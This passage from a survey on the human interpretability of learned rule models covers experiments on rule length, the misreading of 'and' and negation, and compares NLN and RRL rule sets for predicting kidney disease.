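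The mushroom result is weaker than it looks because its 250 judgments cover only ten pairs of rules. Many workers also judged several pairs, but the statistical test assumes that all judgments are independent. The experiment is good evidence that people do not always find short rules more plausible, but it does not show that they generally find long ones more plausible.

Misreading "and" may explain part of the preference. In "friends and colleagues came to the party", nobody has to be both. Kliegr and colleagues describe an experiment in which people shaded diagrams to show what they thought "and" meant, and about a quarter shaded everything in either group. Someone who reads "and" this way would probably think each added condition makes a rule cover more cases, when it makes the rule cover fewer. One person in the *RuleMatrix* study also had trouble seeing that all the conditions in a rule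 must hold.

To screen out workers who made this mistake, Fürnkranz and colleagues added test questions in which one rule contained conditions that could not both be true. The share of workers who failed the opening quiz rose from 11 to 31 per cent for cities and from 13 to 44 per cent for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but not for mushrooms. With so many more workers excluded, those who passed may also have differed from the earlier group in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

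Wording can prevent some of this confusion. Kliegr and colleagues recommend using "and" to join full statements rather than categories, because its meaning is clearer that way. "The applicant has a salary AND the applicant has proof of identity" is longer than "salaried and identified applicants", but much harder to misread.

What people already know also affects how much detail they want. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which 100 students compared models of different sizes. The students found larger models more understandable for labour data, a subject the researchers expected them to know well, and smaller models more understandable for contact lenses, which the researchers did not expect them to know well. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. They preferred a display that gave every attribute a weight and sorted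 the attributes into those for and against the diagnosis.

A convincing rule can still be wrong, so it is better to show readers the evidence behind each rule than to pad rules with extra conditions. Readers may not use all of that evidence, though. In a third experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues told workers how many films each rule covered and how many it classified correctly. Workers tended to prefer the rule that classified a larger share of its films correctly (correlation 0.24), but the number of films covered made no detectable difference.

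Kliegr and colleagues recommend giving such evidence as plain counts, for example "80 of 100 films", so that people take sample size into account. The display in this experiment already used counts, and the workers still ignored sample size. A warning printed beside any rule based on only a few cases might work better.

### How much harder NOT is to read

Kliegr and colleagues advise designers to avoid negation where feasible in rules that people will read. They cite one study in which negation slowed reasoning and another suggesting that people sometimes ignore or forget it. Both studies are general research on language and psychology and did not test printed rule sets. Kliegr and colleagues call their advice precautionary and say that experiments on negation in machine learning are urgently needed.

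Older experiments support the claim that negation takes effort. Clark and Chase (1972), in *On the Process of Comparing Sentences against Pictures*, asked people whether sentences such as "the star isn't above the plus" matched a picture. Sentences with a negation took longer to check than those without one. Among the negative sentences, the true ones took longer than the false ones.

The negation in a condition like "NOT default" may hardly slow a clerk down if the form reads "Recent default: no", because the form's wording resembles the condition.

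Forgetting a NOT causes more errors than forgetting a whole condition. A clerk who forgets the condition on defaults applies (x1 OR x2) AND x4, which gives the right answer on 13 of the 16 inputs. A clerk who remembers the condition but forgets its NOT applies (x1 OR x2) AND x3 AND x4, which is right on only 10, because it approves three defaulters and rejects the three applicants the bank wants.

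Literal counts don't measure this risk. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning* (Feldman, 2000) found that people have more trouble learning a concept from examples when its shortest formula has more literals. By this measure, the lending formula has a complexity of 4, and it would still be 4 if x3 replaced NOT x3.

Feldman also found that a concept with few positive examples was easier to learn than the same concept with its positive and negative examples swapped. The two have the same complexity, because De Morgan's laws turn one formula into the other without adding literals. Negation can therefore make a concept harder to learn without making its formula longer. The size of the effect may differ when people read a printed rule instead of learning from examples.

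Some negated conditions also mean much more than they seem to. *ESC-Rules* (Glauer, West and colleagues, 2022) trained a neural rule learner on trials of stop-smoking programmes. One of the learned rules lowers a programme's predicted success and contains three negations: NOT "action planning", NOT "somatic" and NOT "at most 35 per cent women".

The last of these means "more than 35 per cent women". NOT "somatic" rules out all drug treatments, because the classification that Glauer and colleagues use counts them as somatic. A reader who does not know the classification would miss this.

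In a rule, NOT "action planning" may mean only that the report of a trial did not mention action planning, because annotators recorded the features they found in the reports. Glauer and colleagues plan to ask experts how much the absence of a feature explains.

### What happens when designers avoid NOT

Many negated conditions have a simple positive form, but some don't:

| Condition | Rewrite | Result |
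|---|---|---|
| NOT age over 40 | Age at most 40 | Same length, no NOT |
| NOT recent default | Clean recent record | Works if the column has only two values |
| NOT (at most 35 per cent women) | More than 35 per cent women | Easier to picture |
| NOT (age from 18 to 30) | Under 18 or over 30 | No NOT, but two separate groups |
| NOT job = technician, with 30 jobs | A list of the other 29 jobs | Much longer |

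Rewriting "NOT age over 40" as "age at most 40" can change a rule, because when age is missing the first condition can be true and the second false. Anyone who rewrites a condition therefore has to check how the model treats missing values.

Keeping the negation is better for the job field, which has 30 possible values. A clerk can check "any job except technician" at a glance. Without the negation, the clerk has to look through 29 names, and an auditor has to compare them with the full list to find the missing one. If the bank later adds a job to its forms, the two versions stop being equivalent, because only the negated condition includes the new job.

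A model that cannot use NOT still needs another way to express negation. To reject applicants who have defaulted, it can use an ordered list of rules that begins "If default, reject", but readers had trouble with ordered lists in two studies. It can also give default a negative weight, but the reader then has to do arithmetic.

An experiment could settle which form is easiest to understand by giving people the same policy written with a visible NOT, as an ordered list, and as a points system. Until someone runs that experiment, the sensible course is to use a positive phrase where ordinary language has one and otherwise keep the NOT visible. Removing the NOT to lower the count of negations could easily make the policy harder to understand.

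### Counting rules instead of testing readers

The experiments on size, order and plausibility did not test the networks that learn rules directly from tables. The papers on those networks mostly rely on counts to assess readability. Qiao and colleagues count rules and conditions for DR-Net, and Soegeng and colleagues count literals for TT-Sparse. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez limit the number and length of FLARE's rules but do not measure how well people understand them.

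Perreault and colleagues define interpretability as the ability to give a model's meaning in terms humans understand. They measure it by the number and average size of the rules, which they call traditional measures. NLN often produces fewer rules than RRL, but these measures don't test whether people understand its rules better.

Carrow, Erwin and colleagues (2025) introduce a network that explains its predictions in text in *Neural Reasoning Networks*. They report that its explanations are shorter than those of the methods they compared, but shorter explanations aren't necessarily easier for people to understand. Glauer and colleagues describe their rules as human-readable but leave the study with users and experts for later.

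### Reading two models of kidney disease

Perreault and colleagues print two kidney models, one from NLN and one from RRL, that illustrate what a test with clinicians could examine. Both classify all 400 patients in the data correctly, and each uses eight of the 24 recorded features.

The printed NLN model predicts kidney disease if any of these rules holds:

1. Albumin is not zero AND haemoglobin is below 14.9 AND packed cell volume is below 48.3.
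2. Red blood cells are abnormal AND haemoglobin is below 14.9 AND packed cell volume is below 48.3.
3. The patient has diabetes.
4. Red blood cells are abnormal AND pus cells are normal AND blood pressure is below 77.4 AND sodium is below 143 AND packed cell volume is above 51.3.

Otherwise, it predicts no disease.

The RRL model has 13 weighted rules, including these ten. A positive number counts towards disease:

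| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Albumin is not zero OR red blood cells are not normal | +0.69 |
| Red blood cell count at most 4.73 | +0.50 |
| Diabetes | +0.31 |
| Red blood cells are not normal | +0.30 |
| Haemoglobin at most 13.0 | +0.22 |
| Haemoglobin above 12.5 | −0.23 |
| Albumin is zero | −0.29 |
| No hypertension | −0.31 |
| Blood glucose at most 160 | −0.83 |
| Serum creatinine at most 1.27 | −1.00 |

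The NLN rules can take far fewer checks to apply than the RRL rules, although the two models have similar numbers of conditions. The four NLN rules contain 12 conditions in total, and most of the 13 RRL rules contain only one. If a patient has no albumin, normal red blood cells and no diabetes, all four NLN rules fail, so a clinician can predict "no disease" after three checks. With RRL, the clinician has to check every rule and add up the points.

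The NLN rules also make medically wrong claims easy to find. A clinician would object to the diabetes rule, because many people with diabetes have healthy kidneys. The rule is correct for all 400 patients only because every patient with diabetes in this dataset also has kidney disease. RRL learned from the same patients, but its 0.31 points make diabetes look like an ordinary risk factor, so a reader is less likely to suspect a problem with the data.

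A clinician might also notice that none of the four rules includes serum creatinine, a standard blood test of kidney function. For a patient with a very high creatinine of 6 but no diabetes, no albumin and normal red blood cells, the printed NLN rules predict no disease. The RRL model at least does not give this patient the 1.00-point deduction for low creatinine, the largest deduction in the table.

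The fourth NLN rule is the strangest. Kidney disease often causes anaemia and high blood pressure, yet this rule requires a high packed cell volume and a blood pressure that is not high. It also requires normal pus cells. It requires sodium below 143, but this excludes few people, since most healthy people meet that condition too. Of the rule's conditions, only abnormal red blood cells clearly suggest disease.

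This rule also produces an odd pattern as packed cell volume rises. Consider a patient without diabetes who has abnormal red blood cells, normal pus cells, a haemoglobin of 14, a blood pressure of 70 and a sodium of 140. At a packed cell volume of 47, the second rule predicts disease. At 50, no rule holds. At 52, the fourth rule predicts disease again. The pattern has no obvious medical reason, and asking a "what if" question would reveal it quickly.

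The fourth rule may exist to cover a few patients that the other rules miss. Missing test results could also have influenced it, because NLN lets a blank partly satisfy a condition. To find out, a clinician would need the records of the patients whom only this rule covers. Perreault and colleagues warn that perfect classification of such a small dataset does not prove that the rules are exact, and they present the rules as ideas for experts to investigate. A non-expert might still mistake the fourth rule's five precise conditions for medical knowledge.

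The RRL model is harder to use but easier to compare with medical knowledge one factor at a time. A clinician can check whether each weight's sign makes sense and whether creatinine should count for more than glucose. Some factors appear in several rules, which hides their total effect. For example, the two haemoglobin rules together add 0.22 points when haemoglobin is up to 12.5, subtract 0.01 when it is between 12.5 and 13.0, and subtract 0.23 when it is above 13.0.

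Albumin and red blood cells require more arithmetic, because three of the ten rules involve them:

| Albumin | Red blood cells | Points from these three rules |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Normal | −0.29 |
| Not zero | Normal | +0.69 |
| Zero | Abnormal | +0.70 |
| Not zero | Abnormal | +0.99 |

Either abnormality alone raises the score by almost a full point, and having both adds only about 0.3 more. A reader would not see this from the separate rules.

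One of RRL's negations is easy to remove. "No hypertension" subtracts 0.31, so a reader has to work out that hypertension makes disease more likely. The model could instead start 0.31 points lower and add 0.31 for hypertension. Every patient whose hypertension status is recorded would keep the same score, and the rule would match the way a doctor thinks about risk.

Perreault and colleagues consider the two models complementary, since one shows combinations of findings and the other shows individual risk factors. The NLN rules should be easier to apply by hand, and their mistakes are easier to spot. Clinicians might still prefer the RRL model, even if they made more mistakes with it, because it closely resembles the weighted display that the medical experts in Kononenko's study chose over short rules.
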